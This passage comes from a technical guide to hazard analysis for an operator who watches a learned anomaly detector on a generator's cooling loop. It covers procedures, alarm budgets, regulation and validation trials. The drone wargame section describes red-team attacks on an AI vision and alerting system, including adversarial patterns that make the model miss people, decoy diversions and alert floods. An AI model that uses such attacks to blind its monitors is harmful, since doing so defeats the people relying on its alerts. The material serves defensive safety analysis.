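An operator who relies on the detector has no prompt to look elsewhere when it is silent, so the procedure has to require a check. A check once a shift cannot catch a loss of flow that ruins the generator in ten minutes, so the station also needs the separately wired flow switch. The check can catch slower problems that the switch misses. For example, the switch acts only below 60 litres a second, so it would not act if the real flow were 80 and the dashboard showed 100.

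A suitable constraint is "Once a shift, a maintenance worker shall read the mechanical gauge and phone the figure to the operator, who shall compare it with the dashboard." The worker should give the figure before hearing what the dashboard shows, because someone who expects 100 can easily read a wobbling needle as 100. The call takes two minutes, and the operator stays in the room. The operator also spends a minute at the start of the shift pressing a test button on the flow lamp, because an unlit lamp could have a dead bulb. The button doesn't test the switch, which engineers have to test during an outage.

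If nobody else is on site at night, the station should schedule the gauge reading for the day shift and claim only one check a day in its analysis.

### A time limit and the authority to act

The rule from the noisy-detector scenario gives the operator four minutes from an alert to obtain a flow indication from outside the network. IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), the second edition of IEC 62682, has a heading for this kind of limit, "allowable response time", which is the longest an operator can wait and still prevent the harm. For the flow switch, which sounds within 30 seconds, it is about nine and a half minutes. For the learned detector nobody can state it exactly, because the alert could come anywhere from half a minute to six minutes after the flow is lost, so the procedure has to assume a six-minute delay.

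Four minutes is too short to find a manager, let alone to wait the hours that Nunes and colleagues' specialists described. The station should therefore authorize the operator on shift to order a shutdown, and require a second person's approval only for the restart. Restarts warrant that check, since two of them accounted for most of the oil spilled at Marshall. If the approval is slow, the station loses electricity production instead of the generator.

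The operator may also be ill or away from the desk. If nobody acknowledges an alert within one minute, it should sound at a second staffed post, where someone has the same authority as the operator.

Grid operators need the authority to disconnect as much load as an emergency requires. Investigators calculated that cutting 1,500 megawatts might have averted the 2003 blackout, and an operator allowed to disconnect only 200 megawatts could not have made that cut.

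Written authority to shut down may not help much if operators expect to be blamed for lost output. Managers should say in advance that a shutdown under the rule is not misconduct, even if the flow later turns out to have been normal. The rule still limits operators' discretion, because it calls for a shutdown only when the independent indication is low or unavailable.

### Between the control room and the security team

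A call from the security team about an intrusion at a neighbouring site could justify raising the prior probability of an attack from 0.01% to 1%. That change would make an alert far more credible than improving the detection rate from 12% to 90% would.

The caller has to tell the operator which readings may be false and what to go by instead. "The flow and pump readings may be false, so go by the lamp" is enough, and the name of the malware is not much help. The operator should report back every unexplained alert that occurred while the process was normal before the shift ends.

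Security staff can also create a hazard. If they disconnect an infected computer during a start-up, they may blank the dashboard or cut off the flow controller. The control structure should therefore include them, with their own constraint: "The security team shall obtain the operator's agreement before disconnecting equipment that carries plant readings or commands." But the operator should not wait for the security team before shutting down.

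Staffing one security desk around the clock takes at least 4.2 full-time people (168 hours a week ÷ 40 hours each), before allowing for holidays and sickness. A small station could share a desk with others, or have an analyst on call who answers within half an hour. That delay is acceptable only because the shutdown does not depend on the analyst.

### Who may suppress an alert or change the threshold

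| Change | Who may make it | Longest duration | Record | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress one repeating alert | Operator, after an engineer confirms the cause | End of the shift | Cause and evidence | Next operator, at handover |
| Raise the threshold or remove a reading | Detector engineer, with the operations manager's approval | 30 days | Known faults that no longer raise an alert | Operators and security team, before any renewal |
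| Send alerts to someone else | Operations manager | 30 days | Who will answer, and how quickly | Monthly count of unanswered alerts |
| Take the detector out of service | Operator | Until engineers have retested it | Reason and time | Engineer, within one working day |

The software should enforce the first three time limits by restoring the old setting unless somebody renews the change. Operators could still renew a one-shift suppression at every handover for a year, so after three renewals the engineer should have to fix the cause or apply for a longer change under the second row. Nobody should be able to suppress the detector's flow alert and the flow switch's alarm at the same time.

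An operator who is allowed to take the detector out of service could do so just to silence annoying alarms. But leaving a failed detector in service seems worse, because operators may rely on its silence. The record and the next-day review should discourage operators from removing it casually.

### Fitting a learned alert into the alarm standards

ISA-18.2 is an American standard for managing alarms in process plants, and IEC 62682 is its international counterpart. Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021) explains that both standards define required and recommended practices. EEMUA 191 is a guide from an association of industrial equipment users. Its fourth edition (EEMUA, 2024) covers the site's alarm philosophy (its written rules for alarms), the staff and other resources needed for alarm work, and the operator's response.

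The standards treat an alarm as a signal to act. IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, defines an alarm as indicating a problem that requires operator action, drawing on ISA-18.2 and EEMUA's guide. According to BSI's *BS EN 62682:2015* (2015), an earlier European edition of the IEC standard, an alarm system is mainly meant to notify operators of abnormal process conditions or equipment malfunctions and to support their response.

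A learned detector's alert is hard to build a procedure around because it reports unusual readings, which can occur when the process is normal, and doesn't specify a response. Telling operators to shut down the generator is too strong a response to an alert that is usually false, while telling them to "be aware" gives them no action to take.

One solution is to define the response as a check. The alarm "Pump too slow for reported flow" then has a required action (look at the flow lamp), a time limit and a rule for what to do with the result. If every check counted as a response, though, almost any notification would probably qualify as an alarm, and the alarm list would soon fill up. A check should therefore count only if the operator can finish it in time and the result determines whether to give a command. An alert suggesting that the generator has run slightly warm for weeks meets neither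 condition, so it should go to a named engineer with a deadline, not to the operator.

In a small system, engineers can write a response for each pair of readings that could disagree. The cooling loop's four readings form six pairs, so it would need six responses. The 143 channels of the sodium loop in Blakely's study form 10,153 pairs. For a plant of that size, engineers would have to write one response for each piece of equipment instead and accept that some will be vague.

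### Published alarm rates

Emerson, which makes control systems, gives typical alarm targets for one operator. According to Chemical Engineering, sites often copy such figures directly from EEMUA 191, ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682, and commonly set their own action limits, the levels at which someone must intervene.

| Measure for one operator | Target | Action limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per day | Under 288 | Over 432 |
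| Average alarms per hour | Under 12 | Over 18 |
| Average alarms per ten minutes | 1–2 | Over 3 |
| Ten-minute periods with more than ten alarms | Under 1% | Over 5% |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | Over 10 |
| Time in alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 5% |

IChemE defines an alarm flood as alarms arriving faster than the operator can manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

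These figures cover all of an operator's alarms, so a detector can add only as many alerts as the ordinary alarms leave room for. Three false alerts a day would take up about 1% of the daily target, but the grid operator's software, with 288 a day, would use up all of it.

The targets also count every alarm equally, although a machine-learning alert takes longer to resolve than an alarm with an obvious cause. At four minutes each, 288 alerts a day would take 19 hours to resolve. A site could meet the published rates and still have an unworkable detector.

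### Agreeing an alarm budget

An alarm budget should start from the time operators have to check alerts. Suppose engineers time several operators and find that looking at the lamp, comparing the readings and writing the record takes four minutes. The night-shift operators, who work alone, say they can spare 20 minutes a shift without neglecting the generator. That allows five alerts a shift, or ten a day, which is a false-positive rate of about 0.35%.

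The engineers then show the operators how many known faults the detector catches at ten false alerts a day and at three. Operators who see only the number of alerts will ask for fewer. If the detector catches 14 of 20 faults at three false alerts a day and 15 at ten, they may reasonably decide that catching one more fault isn't worth checking seven more false alerts a day. Managers should not make this choice alone, because they don't answer the alerts.

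The agreement should also specify what happens when the detector exceeds its alert budget. Raising the threshold is quick, but retraining the model or replacing a worn sensor may remove the false alerts without losing any detections. After a month, the staff should count how many alerts led to a lamp check within four minutes. If only half did, the budget was too high.

An average can hide the hours when alerts arrive together. The next table adds up the operator's work in minutes, with all figures invented.

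| Work | Ordinary 12-hour shift | One hour of start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp test and gauge call | 3 | 0 |
| Detector alerts, four minutes each | 6 | 24 |
| Calls to the security team, five minutes each | 5 | 10 |
| Ordinary alarms, one minute each | 60 | 12 |
| Starting the generator | 0 | 30 |
| Total | 74 of 720 | 76 of 60 |

Operators have ample spare time in an ordinary shift, but the start-up hour contains 16 minutes more work than they can fit in. Its 18 alarms and alerts would be within the published action limit even if that were the average hourly rate. Operators will skip something, probably the lamp check, because the flow has been normal on all other occasions.

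A second trained person could respond to the detector and call the security team, leaving the operator with 42 minutes of work. The constraint would be "Nobody shall start the generator unless a second trained person is in the control room." A station that can't provide one could mark the detector as "not monitored" during start-up and rely on the flow switch. The station would lose some protection, but its staff would know that, which they wouldn't if the procedure required checks that nobody had time to make.

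### Training, skills and working without the detector

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* is the main official advice on this subject. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published this voluntary advice in December 2025 with eight partner agencies from seven countries, including the United States. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment.

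CISA warns that false alarms add to operators' mental load, distract them and may lead to further mistakes. It also warns that overreliance can cause operators to miss safety information that the AI has missed, and to lose the skill of running equipment by hand. CISA wants owners to understand how a system's false positives compare with the base rate of true positives, which they can calculate using Bayes' theorem.

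Its recommendations support several of the constraints above. Staff should learn to check AI output against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature, voltage or their own senses, and should know what to do when the output is wrong. Owners should write procedures that define each person's role. They should also keep a human involved in important decisions and limit AI's active control of equipment when no human is involved.

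CISA expects human oversight to help detect and correct the AI's errors. In a control room, the operator needs a reading from outside the network to do this.

The advice gives few numbers. In an example about generator maintenance, CISA asks for erroneous alarms to be "rare" without saying how rare, so each site still has to set its own limit. CISA is firmer about large language models, the technology behind chatbots, saying they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". A station that used one to summarise alerts would have to make sure that an alert could not be closed because of an explanation the model had invented.

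CISA recommends that sites set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems and include ways to bypass or replace the AI in their safety and incident-response procedures. In the cooling loop, the rule could read, "The operator shall take the detector out of service after one failed test fault or 15 false alerts in a shift." Fifteen false alerts is three times the agreed budget. The operator would still have the ordinary alarms, flow switch and gauge. A station without a flow switch would have to post somebody with a radio at the gauge, and would have no fallback for a sudden loss of flow if it had nobody to post.

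Operators also need practice at checking the flow and temperatures without waiting for the detector to alert them. Each operator could work one shift every three months with the detector's panel covered, while an engineer watches its alerts in another room so that the station stays protected. This would take four engineer shifts a year for each operator, or 20 for a station with five operators.

PNNL, a US government laboratory, has a useful method for training grid operators. It reports that in simulator exercises with four utilities, the trainer paused periodically to ask questions that tested how well operators understood the situation. A trainer at the cooling loop could ask, "How do you know that water is flowing?" An operator who mentions the lamp or the gauge has understood, but one who answers "there's no alert" needs more training. PNNL has also added AI literacy training, and offers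 credit towards grid operators' professional certification to encourage utilities to take part. The credit may make it easier to release operators from their shifts.

### Nuclear guidance

Nuclear regulators have discussed operators' use of AI but appear to have set few specific rules. The Canadian, UK and US regulators published a joint paper on AI in nuclear applications (CNSC, ONR and NRC, 2024), but stated that it was neither a requirement nor guidance. NucNet reports that they concluded success would depend on "the right balance of trust" between operators and AI. That balance is hard to write into a procedure because compliance and reliance may need to change in opposite directions.

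In Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025), an NRC official described existing US regulations as fairly flexible. The agency was still deciding whether to write one central guide on AI. The NRC (2026) announced its seventh AI workshop in September 2026, so the discussion continues. According to Nuclear Engineering International, it is unclear whether operator training would have to change and whether AI systems would need a switch for handing control back to operators. Until regulators settle these questions, a nuclear plant would have to justify its rules for a learned detector under the general requirements for operators, training and alarms.

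### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard or stop it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the article's application to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, which include critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. A high-risk system already in service before the relevant date generally comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. Lawyers would need to assess whether retraining a detector for a new pump counts as such a change.

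It is also uncertain whether the cooling-loop detector would be high-risk. For electricity supply, that depends on whether it is a "safety component". Under the amended rules, it is one only if the supplier's intended purpose for it is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* includes two examples of systems that detect anomalies in grid data. The first supports decisions about stability or shutdown and is high-risk. The second detects anomalies for a human operator to check and is not high-risk, because it only enriches the operator's decision. The cooling-loop detector seems to match both descriptions. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, which makes the second example harder to defend.

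McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* explains that systems intended only for cybersecurity fall outside the category. A supplier could therefore sell the same detector as a security product and avoid Article 14, while the operator still treated the absence of an alarm as proof that water was flowing. The hazard comes from what the operator believes, whatever purpose the supplier states, so a station should write its constraints without waiting for the legal classification.

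Companies that supply or use either kind of detector must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. The 2026 amendment softened this duty, which originally required them to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. A short course on how AI works might satisfy it, but the cooling-loop operator would learn more from an hour spent reviewing recordings of faults that the station's own detector missed.

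## Testing the scenarios and the requirements

An analysis can omit a way for the generator to overheat, or it can contain the right scenario but a constraint that operators cannot follow. A reviewer can look for missing scenarios by reading the analysis, but has to watch operators at work to find out whether they can follow the constraint.

### Looking for gaps on paper

The easiest check is to count the entries in the table of unsafe control actions. The cooling-loop operator has three commands, and each can be unsafe in four ways, so the table has 12 slots. Only seven are filled, and a reviewer should ask for a reason for each of the five empty ones. Shutting down, for example, has no entry for duration because it is a single command. But leaving out an operator who switches the pump to manual too late is a mistake, because the generator would overheat just as it would if the operator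 never switched.

Counting reveals gaps only for controllers already in the diagram, so if the analyst forgot the detector engineer, it will not show the omission.

*STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) offers a similar check for loss scenarios, sorting them into four classes that together cover the whole control loop. The table applies these classes to an operator who should shut down the generator after cooling flow is lost.

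| Where control breaks down | Scenario to look for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Feedback shows the loss of flow, but the operator does not order a shutdown | Operator waits for a manager |
| Feedback | Flow is lost, but the feedback does not show it | Old readings replace live ones and the detector is silent |
| Command path | Operator orders a shutdown, but the command does not arrive | Intruder blocks the command |
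| Generator | The command arrives, but the generator keeps running | Shutdown mechanism jams |

The silent-detector and noisy-detector scenarios belong in the first two rows, and the other two rows are still empty. This is a serious gap, because an intruder who can alter readings on the plant network may also be able to block a command sent over it. The missing safeguards are a stop button wired directly to the generator and a way to confirm, without relying on the network, that the generator has stopped.

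Thomas lists 14 projects that used this procedure and reports that each one uncovered critical scenarios that people had previously overlooked. The projects had no comparison group, so some of those scenarios may have been found simply because people looked again. The procedure also takes longer to teach.

Past accidents provide a stricter check if the analysts do not know about them. Leveson and Thomas say that in some comparisons of this kind, only STPA found the cause of the accident. A station could withhold its own incident reports from the analysts and see whether their scenarios include what happened. An incident that matches no scenario shows a gap in the analysis.

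### Whether different analysts agree

The most detailed measurements of agreement are for STAMP-CAST, which applies the accident theory behind STPA to past accidents. In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023), 30 people in safety-related jobs analysed a fatal collision between an Uber automated car and a pedestrian, then repeated the analysis four weeks later. The researchers gave them the control structure and 17 contributory factors, so participants only had to match each factor to a control or feedback link and classify the failure.

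The researchers compared ten of the participants with one another. One person's analysis typically matched 57% of another's, well below the 80% the researchers considered acceptable. People agreed with their own earlier analysis about as often, at 54% on average. Most were new to the method and had an hour for each analysis, so experienced teams might do better. But an analyst of a control room has to draw the diagram and think of the causes, which leaves more room to disagree. People who repeat an STPA also show only weak to moderate consistency.

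In *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, McCormack, Read and colleagues (2023) compared STPA and three related methods with a benchmark analysis. STPA found the largest share of the benchmark's risks. But only one analyst used each method, so STPA may have done best because its analyst was the most skilled.

Combining several people's analyses may help. *Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation*, which tested a related method, found that individuals' results matched an expert analysis poorly, but that pooling them improved the match significantly. The STAMP-CAST researchers warn that pooling unreliable analyses also adds false entries. This seems acceptable in a hazard analysis, because a reviewer can delete a wrong entry in minutes but cannot review one that nobody recorded.

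### Estimating what both analysts missed

Two independent lists also give an estimate of what is missing from both. Biologists use the same calculation to count animals: they tag and release some, then see what share of the next catch has tags. Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, applied it to two contractors competing for the same British defence project. If the lists contain $N_1$ and $N_2$ hazards and share $N_{12}$, the estimated total is

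$$\hat{N} = \frac{N_1 N_2}{N_{12}}$$

Midway through the project, the contractors had 45 and 33 hazards with 22 in common, which gives an estimated total of 67.5. Together they had found 56, so about 11 were probably missing. By the end they had 40 and 41 with 35 in common, which gives an estimated total of 46.9, and together they had found 46.

Suppose two analysts of the cooling loop list 18 and 15 unsafe control actions, of which 12 match. The estimated total is 22.5 and they have found 21 between them, so one or two are probably missing. The estimate is better read as a minimum, because the formula assumes that the analysts work independently and that every entry is equally easy to find. If both think only about attacks, both will leave out the needless shutdown, and their close agreement will make the list look nearly complete.

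Matching the entries also takes judgement. One contractor wrote "human error" where the other listed inadequate training, poor manuals and a stressful workplace. If a reviewer recognised only six of the 12 matches in the cooling-loop lists, the estimate would double to 45.

### The drone wargame

A wargame tests an analysis against people who are trying to defeat it. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) describes a wargame by the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, presented in March 2026. The system was a swarm of drones watching the perimeter of a military base under one human operator. A computer-vision model detected people, and an AI agent turned the operator's intentions into commands for the drones.

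A blue team, which knew the design of a drone system, used STPA-Sec to anticipate attacks and choose defences. A red team used a modified version to plan attacks without seeing the design. It first worked out what any such system would have to do, such as plan a route, avoid obstacles and recognise events worth reporting. All five responsibilities it identified existed in the real design. Both teams named the same four losses, though blue put loss of life first and red put loss of sensitive information first. Blue missed one hazard that red found, the drone becoming uncontrollable.

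Red proposed 21 attacks, of which 20 were relevant to the system. Blue had anticipated 10 of the 21. Three attacks succeeded, seven partly succeeded and 11 failed.

These totals are not enough to judge how well the analysis worked, because they do not show which, if any, of the ten successful attacks blue had anticipated. A successful attack points to a missing scenario if blue had not anticipated it, and to a weak constraint if blue had. A station that runs its own wargame should record whether blue anticipated each attack and whether the attack succeeded.

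Walsh and colleagues discuss three attacks on the alerting function in detail. All three were meant to cause the same unsafe control action, in which a drone issues no alert when an unidentified person is present.

| Why no alert would sound | Blue's defence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Intruders look like friendly forces | Tags that identify friendly forces | Attack fails |
| A visual pattern makes the vision model miss a person | Blue considered special training and filtering of the images | Needs a practical test |
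| Ambiguous signs draw the drone away from the real threat | None | Attack succeeds |

The diversion is the most useful of these for a control room, because the vision model can work correctly while the drone's camera is pointed at the wrong place. An alert that sends the cooling-loop operator to the mechanical gauge also takes their attention off the dashboard.

Red also proposed overwhelming the operator with alerts from several drones, which would turn a useful detector into a noisy one. Walsh and colleagues report no trial in which a person had to deal with those alerts.

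They conclude that STPA-Sec lets defenders anticipate attacks and develop defences. The exercise modestly supports this, since the blue team anticipated nearly half of the attacks the red team proposed. But no second blue team used another method, so the exercise cannot show that STPA-Sec did better than an alternative would have. The teams judged most outcomes on paper. The miss rate of 11 out of 21 is specific to this exercise, because a different red team would have proposed different attacks. Unlike a drone swarm, a plant also has a physical process that keeps heating up while people decide what to do.

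### What language models and simulation add

Early attempts to use language models for STPA had mixed results. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) found ChatGPT inadequate without human intervention, but thought careful collaboration with it could outperform human experts. In *Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024), ChatGPT produced no satellite hazard that met the *STPA Handbook*'s definition. Models have improved greatly since, so neither result is a good guide to what they can do now.

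Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a more recent tool that checks completeness instead of leaving this to the model. It creates a slot for every command and every way that command could be unsafe, and the model must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply. Using models from five vendors, the tool produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. A tool like this would have caught the late switch to manual, but would still miss a controller left out of the diagram.

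Tetteh and colleagues warn that such tools can cite safety standards that do not exist or write constraints too vague to test. They also had trouble comparing the output of different models. An early version of the tool reported total disagreement because the models used different names for the same controllers. The next version, which counted shared words, found a match rate 43 to 61 percentage points lower than a comparison by meaning did. Anyone using the two-list estimate on computer-written lists should therefore check the matches by hand.

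Language models can produce entries quickly and at little cost, so the work shifts to reviewing them. In Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, a language model listed 1,159 hazards for a hiking-trail recommendation app in a few minutes, for under two dollars. With human supervision, it merged them into 50. The analysis also exposed a flaw that would matter in any control room. Nothing in the team's monitoring plan ensured that an operator would regularly look at the dashboard or keep looking after too many notifications.

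It is harder to tell whether the added entries make an analysis more complete. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, reports that a model-assisted workflow saved experts' time on a small manufacturing example but found less than experts did alone. There is also little to compare the models' work with. According to *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026), no structured dataset of STPA results existed before the one it introduces.

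Simulation can test whether an unsafe command causes harm. In *ARCADE & Tier 1 Analysis*, Hahn (2026) describes software from Sandia National Laboratories that tries such commands on a simulated nuclear plant. The software can't try every combination, since there are more than 75 million ways to choose five events from 100, so it starts with single commands and follows up on those that disturb the plant most. One search led Hahn to add a rupture disc to a relief valve. When the software repeated the attack, opening the valve no longer caused harm, although Hahn notes that the disc may not suit the plant's operating needs.

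Repeating the original scenario after a design change is good practice for any constraint, but Hahn's search acts on equipment, so it cannot show whether an operator would believe an alert.

### A simulator trial for the cooling loop

The station needs a simulator to see how operators respond to a real loss of flow, which might happen once in ten years. Its monthly count of lamp checks already shows how they respond to false alerts. The trial below is a proposal with invented numbers, not a published protocol.

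Each operator works ten four-hour sessions on different days. The water flows normally in nine of them, and in the other it stops while the dashboard still shows 100 litres a second. Each operator experiences only one loss of flow because anyone fooled once will watch the lamp closely afterwards. Operators know that faults may occur but not that the trial concerns the detector. The organisers promise not to show individual results to managers.

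The flow lamp works throughout, but the flow switch's audible alarm stays off, as if its sounder had failed, because it would otherwise reveal the loss regardless of what the detector did. Further sessions with the sounder on would test the complete design.

| Group | False alerts in 40 hours | What happens after the flow stops |
|---|---|---|
| Few false alerts | 5 (three a day) | Detector raises an alert after 30 seconds |
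| More false alerts | 17 (ten a day, the agreed budget) | Detector raises an alert after 30 seconds |
| Silent detector | 5 (three a day) | No alert; a worker phones after four minutes to say that the hall is hot |

The organisers record three measures:

- **Time to check** runs from the alert or phone call until the operator looks at the lamp or reaches the gauge. In the silent group, they also count how many operators look before the phone rings, which is a direct measure of reliance.
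- **Time to act** runs from that check until the operator orders the shutdown.
- **Needless shutdowns** are those ordered while water is flowing normally. The organisers count separately any that the procedure required, for example because the lamp had failed and the gauge was out of reach.

Average times can hide the most serious failures. If four operators check within a minute and a fifth never checks, the average among those who checked is under a minute, but the fifth has lost the generator. The main result should therefore be the share of operators who shut down within ten minutes of losing flow, and the station should set its pass mark before the first session.

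A station with a training simulator should use it for these tests. A nuclear plant without one might start from Asherah, the simulated plant in Hahn's work, which can connect to outside operator displays but lacks a full set of alarms.

### How many operators the trial needs

Suppose the station wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that at least 95% of operators would shut down in time. If the true share were exactly 95%, the chance that $n$ operators would all succeed is $0.95^n$. A perfect result is convincing only if that chance is 5% or less:

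$$0.95^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58.4$$

Each group therefore needs 59 operators if all of them succeed, or 93 if one fails. Even with no failures, three groups would take 177 operators and 7,080 hours of simulator time.

Nearly all of this effort is needed because losses of flow are rare. In the group with more false alerts, 59 operators would see about 1,000 false alerts but only 59 losses of flow, so the trial would measure needless shutdowns much more precisely than missed ones. Waiting for 59 real losses at one station would take about 590 years. The trial avoids this wait by putting a loss in one session out of ten, but operators who meet faults that often are probably more alert than they would be at work. The results would therefore probably overstate how well they perform somewhat, as in the earlier experiments where volunteers saw several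 alarms a minute.

A station with five operators has too few to run this trial alone. Even if all five succeeded, the station could claim with 95% confidence only that at least 55% of such operators would succeed. Stations with the same display and procedure could combine their results. Otherwise, the station should rely on an automatic shutdown rather than the operator as its main protection.

A small trial is still worth running because a single failure can reveal a design fault. If one operator out of five phones a manager before shutting down, the trial has shown that operators' written authority to shut down does not always work in practice, even though five operators are too few to estimate how often it fails.

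### Signs of a weak analysis

| Sign | What it implies | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| An unsafe control action includes "because the detector is silent" | The analyst has stopped looking for other causes | State only the true condition of the plant, and move the cause to a scenario |
| No entry covers a needless shutdown | A rule to obey every alert will look safe | Add the entry and test every constraint against it |
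| Every scenario involves false readings | Nobody has considered blocked commands or jammed equipment | Write scenarios for all four parts of the control loop |
| The diagram omits the people who tune the detector | A threshold change can remove a safeguard without review | Add them, with their commands and feedback |
| One detection rate covers all attacks | Silence gets credit for attacks that the detector never flags | Use a separate rate for each scenario |
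| Two colleagues produce nearly identical lists | They may share a blind spot | Ask an operator who has seen neither list to write a third |
| A constraint tells the operator to "remain vigilant" | No test could show that it has failed | Name the action, the time limit and a reading from outside the network |
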